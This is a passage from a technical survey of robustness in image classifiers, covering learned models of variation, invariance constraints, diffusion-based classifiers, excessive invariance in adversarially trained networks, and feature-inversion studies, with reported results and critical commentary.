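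For ImageNet, they learned each corruption from ten classes, then trained and tested classifiers on 50 other classes. The classifiers trained with G beat standard training on all five corruptions, for example by 53.0% to 26.9% on brightness, so the learned changes carried over to new classes. The evidence against ordinary augmentation is less convincing. The AugMix classifier scored only 0.6% on brightness, 0.7% on contrast and 1.1% on snow, all below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes, so something probably went wrong in those runs. On the other two corruptions, AugMix did better than training with G in fog (29.1% to 24.6%) and worse in frost (29.5% to 36.0%).

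Learned models of variation can also be combined. Applying a brightness model and a contrast model to the same training pictures raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9% on ImageNet pictures with both changes, although training included no real pictures with both.

### Requiring the same output

A classifier can train on pictures from G and still give different outputs for a picture and its altered copy. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, therefore made equal outputs a condition of training. Their aim was to train on data from several sources, such as hospitals that stain tissue differently, and then classify data from a new source. Training minimizes the ordinary loss subject to

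$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(f(x),f(G(x,e))\big)\big]\le\gamma\quad\text{for every }e$$

Here D measures how far apart two outputs are, and γ is a small tolerance. In practice, the algorithm adds D to the loss with a weight λ and adjusts λ during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar D-\gamma)\big)$$

where D̄ is the average difference in a batch and η is a step size. While the outputs differ by more than γ, λ rises and the network comes under more pressure to make them equal. Once they agree closely enough, λ falls. The penalty that Yang and colleagues used for rotations had a fixed λ.

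The most informative test used ColoredMNIST, a set of red and green digits. As *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) explains, the dataset's makers gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. A classifier that uses only shape can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 90% of the pictures in one source, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. A network trained on the first two sources does best on them by relying on colour, which then misleads it on the third.

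Robey and colleagues learned a model of variation, G, that could turn a red 5 into a green 5, and used it in four ways. Each column of the table gives percent accuracy on one source after training on the other two.

| Training | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Augmentation with G | 72.0 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
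| Penalty with fixed λ | 73.3 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| Constraint with augmentation | 72.7 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 59.0 |
| Constraint | 73.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

Robey later made this work a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). On average, augmentation scored 20.2 percentage points lower than training with the constraint. Both methods had the same model of colour variation, G, and differed only in how training used it. Comparing outputs closed about half of the gap, raising the average from 48.3% to 58.1%, and adjusting λ until the outputs agreed closed the rest.

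Augmentation falls short partly because it scores each picture separately. Suppose half of the training pictures keep their original colours, which match the label 85% of the time, and the other half have random colours. Colour then matches the label in 67.5% of all pictures, so a network can still lower its loss by giving colour some weight. The constraint penalizes that weight directly, because it makes the output change when the colour does.

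This can't be the whole explanation. Shape would still be the better clue in that mixture, yet the augmented network scored only 22.5% on the third source, not much more than the 10% it would get from colour alone. Perhaps the network learned to tell generated pictures from real ones, or G didn't recolour every digit convincingly. It is also unclear why adding augmentation to the constraint lowered the average by 9.5 points.

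Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also violates the assumptions of the theory behind the constraint, because the label influences the colour in ColoredMNIST. Augmentation can work on this kind of data. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* found that random changes of hue and position made a network rely less on colour. Still, comparing the two uses of G shows that training with a good model of variation doesn't guarantee an invariant network.

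On real pictures, the benefit of the constraint depended on the kind of variation. For tissue samples from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 94.8%, probably because the hospitals' pictures differ mainly in colour and brightness, which G could reproduce. For aerial photographs, it rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%. On a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the constraint helped most on sketches but lowered accuracy on paintings from 83.2% to 80.6%.

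The constraint also works without a learned G. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) applies it to the predefined transformations in common augmentation pipelines.

### Perturbation sets learned from pairs

MUNIT learns from two unmatched collections, so nothing guarantees that it changes only the weather. Pairs of pictures that show the same thing before and after a change give much more direct evidence. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn from such pairs with a *conditional variational autoencoder*. One part of this network compresses the change between the two pictures into a short code z, and another part, the decoder g, recreates the second picture from the first picture and the code. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that short codes stand for typical changes.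 The learned perturbation set is then

$$S(x)=\{\,g(x,z):\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

This is again an ε-ball, but it limits the code z instead of the pixels. A small change in z can alter every pixel, as fog does, and the adversary can search for the worst z with the same gradient methods it would use on pixels. Robust accuracy is therefore precisely defined for fog or blur, provided the decoder is accurate.

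Wong and Kolter learned a set of this kind from the common corruptions of CIFAR-10 and used it to test two networks that others had trained to withstand pixel changes. Both networks labelled about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly. In the hardest of three worst-case tests, accuracy fell to 20.6% for the network trained for ℓ2 robustness and 23.6% for the one trained for ℓ∞ robustness.

### Classifying by modelling each class

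In the experiments so far, the model of variation helped with training but was not part of the finished classifier. A *generative classifier* keeps its model. It learns how pictures of each class are distributed, P(x | y), and labels a new picture with the class under which that picture is most probable. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)}{\sum_k P(x\mid k)}$$

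Schott, Rauber and colleagues built such a classifier for handwritten digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They call the approach *analysis by synthesis* because the system recognizes a digit by testing how well its model of each class accounts for the image.

A simplified version shows where the robustness could come from. Suppose each class has a model that can generate many versions of its digit, and the classifier picks the class whose model can generate the image closest to x. As with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a perturbation of size ε or less cannot change the label if the second-best class is more than 2ε further away than the best. But a class model can also generate a slanted 3 that is not among the stored examples a nearest-neighbour classifier would use. Its range must still be limited, because a model of 3s that could also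 generate 5s would remove the gap between the classes.

Schott and colleagues derived bounds on their classifier's robustness and tested it with many attacks, including one designed to exploit its structure. They report state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes and to changes in only a few pixels. They also found that most successful attacks strongly changed the digit towards looking like the class it was mistaken for, which human labellers can check.

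Photographs are much harder to model than digits, and having a generative model doesn't ensure robustness. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested three earlier generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, and they scored 0%, 0% and 8.2%.

Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model instead. Such a model receives a noisy picture and a class label and predicts the noise. If the label is right, the prediction should be more accurate, so the classifier adds noise n to the picture at many levels t, measures the error for every class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error:

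$$E_y(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[w_t\,\lVert \hat n(x_t,t,y)-n\rVert^2\Big],\qquad P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k(x)}}$$

Here x_t is the picture with noise added at level t, n̂ is the model's prediction, and w_t is a weight. The formula is exact only if the error matches the true probability of the picture, apart from a constant. Real models meet this condition only roughly.

"Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model" proves that an ideal diffusion model would classify a picture by its weighted distances from real examples of each class. "Ideal" here means having the lowest possible error on both the training and the test pictures. This ideal classifier had a robust accuracy of 100% in tests, which the paper takes as support for using accurate generative models. But the classifier has the original of every attacked picture in memory, and a nearest-neighbour rule with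 the same memory would also be perfect at 8/255. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new pictures. The paper's actual diffusion model had a robust accuracy of 35.9%.

They then added a step before classification that adjusts the picture five times, by up to 8/255 per pixel in total, to make it more typical under the diffusion model, whatever its class. The table gives accuracy in percent on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. The warping attack moves neighbouring pixels by small amounts.

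| Classifier | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Adjustment, then ordinary network | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Adjustment, then diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

The full method beat adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes by 4.8 points, or about 24 pictures. Most of its ℓ∞ robustness seems to come from the adjustment, which uses a model of what pictures in general look like. An ordinary network with the same adjustment scored 71.7%, and modelling each class separately added only four points.

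### Stronger attacks and their cost

An earlier diffusion defence, DiffPure, gives a reason to treat reported robust accuracy with caution. DiffPure adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its reported robust accuracy was 71.3%, but Chen and colleagues lowered this to 44.5% with an attack that computed the exact gradient through the whole process, averaged it over several random runs and took larger steps.

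They could not attack their full method as thoroughly, because computing the exact gradient through five adjustments takes too much memory. Their main attack approximates the gradient by treating each adjustment as if it left the picture unchanged. With a single adjustment they could run both the exact and approximate attacks, and robust accuracy was 69.5% under the exact attack and 69.9% under the approximate one. This suggests that the approximation is good, but it may miss more weaknesses with five adjustments than with one. They also tried an attack that looks for pictures the adjustment would leave unchanged, and it did no better.

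The warping results need more testing too. The warping attack did not change any of the plain diffusion classifier's correct answers, although small pixel changes fooled it on more than half of the pictures. The classifier may be robust to warping, or the attack may not suit it. One could check by raising the limit on warping until the attack succeeds.

All of this is harder because the diffusion classifier needs so much computation. With K classes and T noise levels, it must run its network K × T times for each picture. For 10 classes and 1,000 levels, that would be 10,000 runs, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer so that one run covers all the classes, which cuts the number to T. Using fewer noise levels hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures but greatly reduced robust accuracy, so much of the computation is needed for robustness.

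An attack has to repeat these computations at every step. In *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, Mei, Dong and Xu (2024) argue that this amount of computation makes it difficult to evaluate diffusion-based defences fully under strong attacks. Their design uses a smaller network and fewer noise levels, and they report that it is more robust and needs less computation. However, it no longer tries to generate realistic pictures, and instead turns each picture into an image that stands for a label. If the gain holds up, the robustness of diffusion classifiers may not come from a detailed model of how pictures vary.

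Adversarially trained networks avoid this computation even when they learn from diffusion models. Huang and colleagues use diffusion models only during training, so classifying a picture takes no extra computation.

### Changes the model leaves out

Training with G constrains the classifier only on pictures that G can produce. G has eight numbers to vary, so these pictures extend from the original in at most eight independent directions, out of 3,072 for an SVHN picture. An adversary who changes individual pixels can use all the others. Robey and colleagues don't report pixel attacks on their snow- and haze-trained networks, but there is little reason to expect protection, since the network that Sehwag and colleagues trained on 24 physical transformations had none.

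A network trained in an ε-ball has a model of variation that contains only small pixel changes, so it can still fail under other changes, such as warping. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained network fell from 70.9% under pixel changes to 2.9% under warping.

A learned G can also miss part of the variation it should cover. When Robey and colleagues used a version of G that had trained for only ten steps and produced little but noise, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained without G. Later versions produced more realistic images and gave better results. In 2021, Robey and colleagues acknowledged that a G learned from the training sources can't be expected to capture all the variation in a new source.

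A designer can avoid listing every possible change by specifying what must stay the same. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) does this for road signs. Its system first finds the sign's shape with a laser scanner, then uses a camera image to choose among signs of that shape. Stickers on a stop sign may make a camera-only classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign, but the scanner still detects an octagon. The system therefore rules out every round sign, whatever the sticker pattern.

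The protection works only if the adversary can't fool the scanner, and it doesn't help distinguish signs of the same shape. Telling apart two round signs with different speed limits still depends on the camera, and a small change to the picture may be enough to make the classifier mistake one for the other.

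## Robust networks that ignore too much

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the answer should change. For example, a network might still label a speed limit sign "30" after someone repaints it as "80". The repainted sign would be an *invariance-based adversarial example*, which is an altered input whose true label (the one people give) has changed while the classifier's answer has not.

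As noted earlier, such errors raise a network's robust accuracy when they fall inside the perturbation set.

### Different images with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found the failure in networks with ordinary training. They built a network in which every layer can run backwards. It turns the pixel values of a photograph into an equally long list of numbers. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier makes no use of the rest. They took the scores z_s from photograph A and the unused numbers z_n from photograph B, then ran the network F backwards on the combination:

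$$x^*=F^{-1}\big(z_s^{A},\,z_n^{B}\big)$$

The result looked like photograph B, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as photograph A. The network was a competent classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, a standard network that can't be run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to label the training images but not for using any more. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that indicated the class. A standard network made no errors on these digits in training, but it had learned to ignore much of the digit's shape and mislabelled 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel.

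Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and penalizes the main network whenever the prediction is correct. In the extra-pixel test, this lowered the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where background textures indicated the class, the error rate fell only from 73.7% to 60.0%.

These changes could be of any size. Tramèr and colleagues point out that without a size limit, invariance-based examples are trivial to find, because an adversary can replace an 8 with any real digit of another class that the network mislabels as an 8. The researchers therefore looked for label changes within the ε-balls in which networks are supposed to be robust.

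### Stability and blindness are separate properties

A network can be very sensitive to some changes and blind to others. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, explain this with a linear map, which multiplies the input by a matrix. The matrix's largest *singular value* is the most that the map can stretch any change, so it measures sensitivity. Its *null space* contains the changes that the map turns into zero, which therefore never affect the output. In general, neither property determines the other, as three maps with two inputs show:

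| Map | Largest stretch | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) → (100x₁, 0) | 100 | Any change to x₂ |
| (x₁, x₂) → (0.1x₁, 0) | 0.1 | Any change to x₂ |
| (x₁, x₂) → (0.1x₁, 0.1x₂) | 0.1 | None |

A limit on steepness, such as the Lipschitz bounds described earlier, makes a network stable but doesn't determine which changes it ignores.

The 2019 paper also gives an example with two classes of points that lie on spheres around the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point has 500 coordinates. A classifier that uses only 490 of them to calculate a point's distance from the centre still labels nearly all test points correctly, because the other 10 usually contribute little to that distance.

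An adversary can take a point on the outer sphere, shorten its visible part and lengthen its hidden part, keeping the total length at 1.3. The true label stays the same, but the classifier now assigns the point to the inner sphere. The adversary can also take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen only the hidden part until the total reaches 1.3. The point then belongs to the outer sphere, but the classifier still assigns it to the inner one. The first attack fails on the inner sphere because the visible length there can't exceed 1. The second fails on the outer sphere because the visible part of a correctly classified point is already longer than 1. A researcher who tried only the first attack, which is the usual kind, on the inner sphere would conclude that the classifier was robust there.

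One easy way to make an MNIST classifier robust also makes it ignore changes that alter which digit people see. Suppose the classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so ℓ∞ changes of almost 0.5 rarely affect the resulting black-and-white image. But if someone drew extra strokes of brightness 0.49 on a 1 until people read it as a 4, this step would remove the strokes, and the classifier would process the image as the original 1.

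### Digits that changed for people

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that alters MNIST digits so that people label them differently. It makes rotated, shifted, slanted and resized copies of training digits from other classes, then finds the copy closest to the digit under attack. One version limits the ℓ0 distance, the number of pixels that change by any amount. It groups the pixels where the two digits differ into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative network to pick the most plausible result. This can turn an 8 into a 3 without unnecessary changes elsewhere. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

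The ℓ∞ version moves each pixel towards its value in the other digit, as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study. The table gives the share of altered digits that received a new label.

| Limit on the change | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
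|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues call a change successful when at least 70% of raters agreed on the new label. The 55% and 21% figures are probably based on changes in the most common answer instead. The 2019 paper gives the same percentages but reports that only 48 and 14 digits met the 70% threshold.

They then tested six networks on the digits whose human label had changed. In the next table, "robust" is the usual robust accuracy in percent, and "agree" is the percentage of these changed digits to which the network gave the new human label. Analysis by synthesis is the generative classifier by Schott and colleagues, and its binary version first makes every pixel black or white.

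| Network | ℓ0, robust | ℓ0, agree | ℓ∞ 0.3, robust | ℓ∞ 0.3, agree | ℓ∞ 0.4, robust | ℓ∞ 0.4, agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 80 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 51 |
| Defence designed for ℓ0 | 45 | 38 | 8 | 19 | 0 | 27 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 43 | 58 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Analysis by synthesis, binary | 63 | 47 | 77 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0 | 56 | 92 | 0 | 7 | 16 |
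| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 40 | 27 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 19 |

The undefended network's labels matched people's labels most often under every limit. The two networks with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 never gave the new label.

However, the samples are small. Only 21 digits changed for people at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is 7 digits and the next best network's 19% is 4. The result also depends on the choice of undefended network. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 digits, less often than two of the robust networks did, and on none of the ℓ∞ digits.

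A second experiment is more convincing because it varies only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design against ℓ∞ perturbations of different sizes, up to 0.4. The larger the perturbations in training, the less often a network recognized label changes that people saw. Even networks trained for an ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The excess invariance also extended beyond the limit used in training. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, but it was more likely than an undefended network to miss label changes caused by perturbations of 0.3 or more.

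A proof of robustness doesn't prevent this problem. One network came with a proof that it keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits for every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that always repeated the original label would have had the same scores, because people changed their label on 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now label differently.

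### Why a stable feature can be the wrong one

If networks ignore changes that matter, one might expect their accuracy on ordinary test images to suffer. Tramèr and colleagues show with a simple task why it may not. The true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input contains three kinds of evidence:

$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}z&\text{with probability }\frac12\left(1+\frac1k\right)\\-z&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

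The true label is the sign of x₁, and k describes how varied the inputs are. In the real world, k might be 100, and x₂ would then match the label only 50.5% of the time.

People who assemble a dataset usually remove odd cases and put the rest in a standard form. In the task, this cleaning lowers k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time, so a classifier that uses only x₂ looks very good on both training and test data. (Tramèr and colleagues also include a few wrong labels, which hardly affect these figures.)

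This classifier is also stable. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, an adversary who can change each number by 0.99 can never reverse its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is about 95%. But x₁ is only 0.5 or −0.5, so the same adversary can reverse the true label of every input without affecting the classifier's answer. A classifier that used only x₁ would correctly change its answer each time, yet its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, as usually measured, would be 0%.

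MNIST seems to contain features like x₂, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In general, this count should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since it also depends on the thickness of the pen. But in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect it.

The cleaning also makes it possible for a network to learn excessive robustness. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so even an unlimited supply of them might not include the altered digits that people relabelled. The gap between two classes in a dataset can therefore be wider than the gap between all the inputs that people would assign to those classes. A network can keep its prediction constant throughout the wider gap without making an error on the dataset.

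### What augmentation adds

In the simple task, augmentation solves the problem. If a designer knows that only x₁ matters, they can randomize all the other numbers during training and keep the label. Then x₂ no longer predicts the class, and the network must rely on x₁.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by training networks against an adversary that slightly rotates and shifts each digit, then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to ε. For each digit, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran a 40-step gradient attack on each transformed digit, and trained on the strongest resulting example. The experiment therefore tests augmentation only in combination with adversarial training.

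Robustness to large ℓ∞ changes became harder to learn. With an ε of 0.25 or more, training worked only if it began with a weaker adversary, and robust accuracy fell as ε grew. One would expect this if rotated and shifted digits fill some of the gaps between the classes. Digits with different labels would then lie closer together, and a network couldn't give the same answer throughout a large ball around each one.

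Networks trained this way agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks trained on ℓ∞ changes alone, but when trained for large ε, they still agreed less often than the undefended network. Augmentation usually teaches a network more invariance, but here it helped teach the network where its invariance should end. It corrected only part of the excess invariance, probably because handwriting varies in more ways than rotation and shift.

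### Photographs and smaller changes

An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 is 102/255, almost 13 times the limit usually used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become strongly robust by 2020. They expected the same conflict to appear on photographs once networks could withstand larger changes.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, inspected attacked CIFAR-10 images and saw no difference at a perturbation size of 8/255. At 16/255, some images partly resembled another class, and at 32/255 many clearly did. Low-contrast images changed class at smaller perturbations. The researchers judged the images themselves and did not run a study with raters.

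When the researchers raised ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to conflicting demands, such as having to label a frog "frog" even after it has been altered to look partly like a deer.

Their own method lets the network respond to such changes. For half of the large attacks, the training target mixes the network's output on the original picture with its output on a strongly attacked version. For the other half, the attack must keep the picture similar to the original, according to a learned measure of visual similarity. The full method scored 80.2% on unaltered pictures, compared with 77.2% for a version without these two features. Under a gradient attack at 16/255, the full method scored 22.7% and the reduced version 24.9%, but some of those attacks may have changed the true label. The method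 assumes that the network's own output is a fair stand-in for human judgement, although it is in doubt whether the two agree.

Even attacks within the usual limit of 8/255 can change a picture's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network mislabelled. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled them. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of those, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same label, which was not the original one.

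In these 280 cases, the network changed its answer along with the people, so it was not ignoring too much, but the benchmark counted the change as an error. To score 100%, a network would have to keep the original label on pictures that people now see as something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The number of real label changes is uncertain because the three raters knew the purpose of the study and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard to recognize even before an attack. On average, the raters correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures and about 89% of the originals.

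Excessive invariance at 8/255 would show up in the other 7,371 pictures, on which the network kept the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that people would keep it too. The attack was also designed to change the network's answer, whereas Tramèr and colleagues designed theirs to change people's.

When there is no limit on the size of the changes to an image, adversarial training seems to make a network's invariances somewhat more human. In a test described in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people sorted photographs into 12 categories after each had been strongly altered in a way that left a network's response the same. People recognized the photographs made for an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 better than those made for a standard one, but the paper concludes that many of the robust network's invariances were still peculiar to it. *A New Kind of Adversarial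 Example* (2026) cites a similar finding by Nie and colleagues that images far from natural that keep their label in one network often lose it in another.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks in 2026. For each pair of networks, a search adjusted an image generator's inputs until the two networks labelled the picture differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures. Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other raters matched individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

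The average had to be near 50%, because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers and people had to side with one of them. Individual networks could still have differed, but none did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

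These pictures did not lie in an ε-ball around any photograph, and the main comparison included no undefended networks, so the mismatch can't be attributed to adversarial training. The errors also can't be classified as too much sensitivity or too much invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues explained in 2018 that the same mislabelled image can be either, depending on which original it is compared with. Among the 17 networks, the study found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

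## What trained networks represent internally

A classifier's output can be invariant to a change in the input even if its internal features are not. Robust accuracy measures only the output, so researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether training has made the features invariant too. They can change an input and measure how much the activations change, or hold the activations fixed and search for different inputs that produce them.

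### Activations before and after a rotation

Kvinge and colleagues use the first method. They pass an image x through the network's feature extractor f₁ at every rotation g in a group G, and measure how far each result lies from the average of them all, f̄₁(x):

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big\lVert f_1(gx)-\bar f_1(x)\big\rVert\right]$$

A score of zero means that rotation never affects the features. M is the average distance between the features of different images. Without M, a network could halve its score by halving all its activations, even though rotated digits would be no easier to match.

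Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks with random rotations and ten networks with built-in equivariance to 45-degree rotations. All twenty scored above 98% on rotated MNIST digits. In the ordinary networks, the outputs and the features just before the classifier became more invariant during training. The earlier layers did not become more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the start. They infer that augmentation produces invariance mainly in the final layers, whereas the equivariant design passes each rotation on from layer to layer.

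This inference relies partly on ruling out the earlier layers, but the test of those layers only checked whether each feature map rotated with the image. It would miss a network that had learned to move its responses from one map to another when the image rotates, as equivariant layers do.

The choice of measure also affects the result. The equivariant networks' features were more invariant than the ordinary networks' by the formula above, but less invariant when Kvinge and colleagues compared feature vectors by angle instead of distance. On images unlike the training digits, untrained networks had the most invariant outputs, because a network with random weights gives nearly the same output for everything. Their features were the least invariant once M was used to correct for this. Low sensitivity to rotation is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything about rotation.

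Kvinge and colleagues also measured four pretrained networks on photographs and their mirror images. SimCLR, which is trained directly to produce similar features for two altered copies of a picture, including mirrored ones, had by far the most invariant features. The networks differed in other ways too, but the result fits the earlier finding that augmentation works better with a penalty on changed outputs.

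### Different images with the same activations

A before-and-after test covers only the changes that a researcher thinks of trying. *Feature inversion* needs no such list. It starts from some picture or from random noise, leaves the network's weights alone, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the activations R match those of a target image x:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert R(x')-R(x)\rVert_2$$

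The differences between x′ and x then have no effect on R. If R recorded only average brightness, for example, any picture with the same average brightness as x would be a perfect match.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 networks by altering a starting image so that its features matched those of a very different target image. With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting image, even though its features nearly matched the target's. With a network adversarially trained against small ℓ2 changes, the result looked like the target. This held for different starting images and for targets from classes absent from training.

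Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far x′ could move from the starting picture. The standard network's features came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's features did so only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training.

Adversarial training thus made the features less sensitive to small pixel changes and more sensitive to large changes in content. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a *prior*, a preference that the designer imposes on what a network learns. A network trained to ignore changes that people ignore should learn features more like the ones people use. However, the researchers judged the likeness of the images by eye and did not test how well other people could recognize them.

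### Images that only the network recognizes

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network. They generated each metamer from noise and kept it only if its activations matched those of the original far better than chance on three measures and the network gave both the same label. Each stage of these networks depends only on the one before, so a match at one stage carries through to the output. Volunteers then sorted the images into 16 categories. If a network ignored only what people ignore, the volunteers should have recognized its metamers.

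People recognized metamers from early stages, which generally resembled the original pictures. For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Listeners' ability to identify words declined in the same way for metamers from two speech-recognition networks.

The result also held for four networks trained without labels, including SimCLR. Their training rewarded similar features for altered copies of the same picture. Rewarding invariance to these chosen alterations did not stop the networks from ignoring many other differences that matter to people.

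People recognized late-stage metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks significantly better than those from standard networks, though still less well than natural photographs. Feather and colleagues also trained control networks with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones, and these did not show the same benefit. Making a standard network's metamers smoother helped people recognize them, but less than adversarial training did, so removing fine noise does not fully explain the gain from adversarial training.

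Other networks also mostly failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but they did better on those from adversarially trained versions. This suggests that each standard network is invariant to many changes that other networks respond to, and that adversarial training removes some of these invariances.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) measured how much two networks' invariances overlap. They synthesized images that gave one network nearly the same features as CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested how similar a second network's features were for the photographs and the synthesized images. A score of 1 means the second network also ignores the differences between them. The table compares this score with the usual kind of similarity score, which compares two networks' features only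 on ordinary photographs.

| Images matched for | Images shown to | Usual similarity | Shared invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Another standard network | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Adversarially trained network | Another adversarially trained network | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Adversarially trained network | Standard network | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Standard network | Adversarially trained network | 0.54 | 0.41 |

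The two standard networks differed only in their random starting weights. They were almost identical by the usual score but shared only some of their invariances. Nanda and colleagues explain that an invariance concerns what happens when someone changes the input, so observing features on a fixed set of photographs can't establish it. The standard pair also made the same prediction on only 35% to 52% of the matched images, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained pair.

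In the worst case, even the adversarially trained pair shared almost nothing. A search for images that matched for the first network but differed as much as possible for the second brought the score below 0.1 for every pair. The search could change every pixel by any amount, so this result doesn't contradict the networks' robustness near real photographs.

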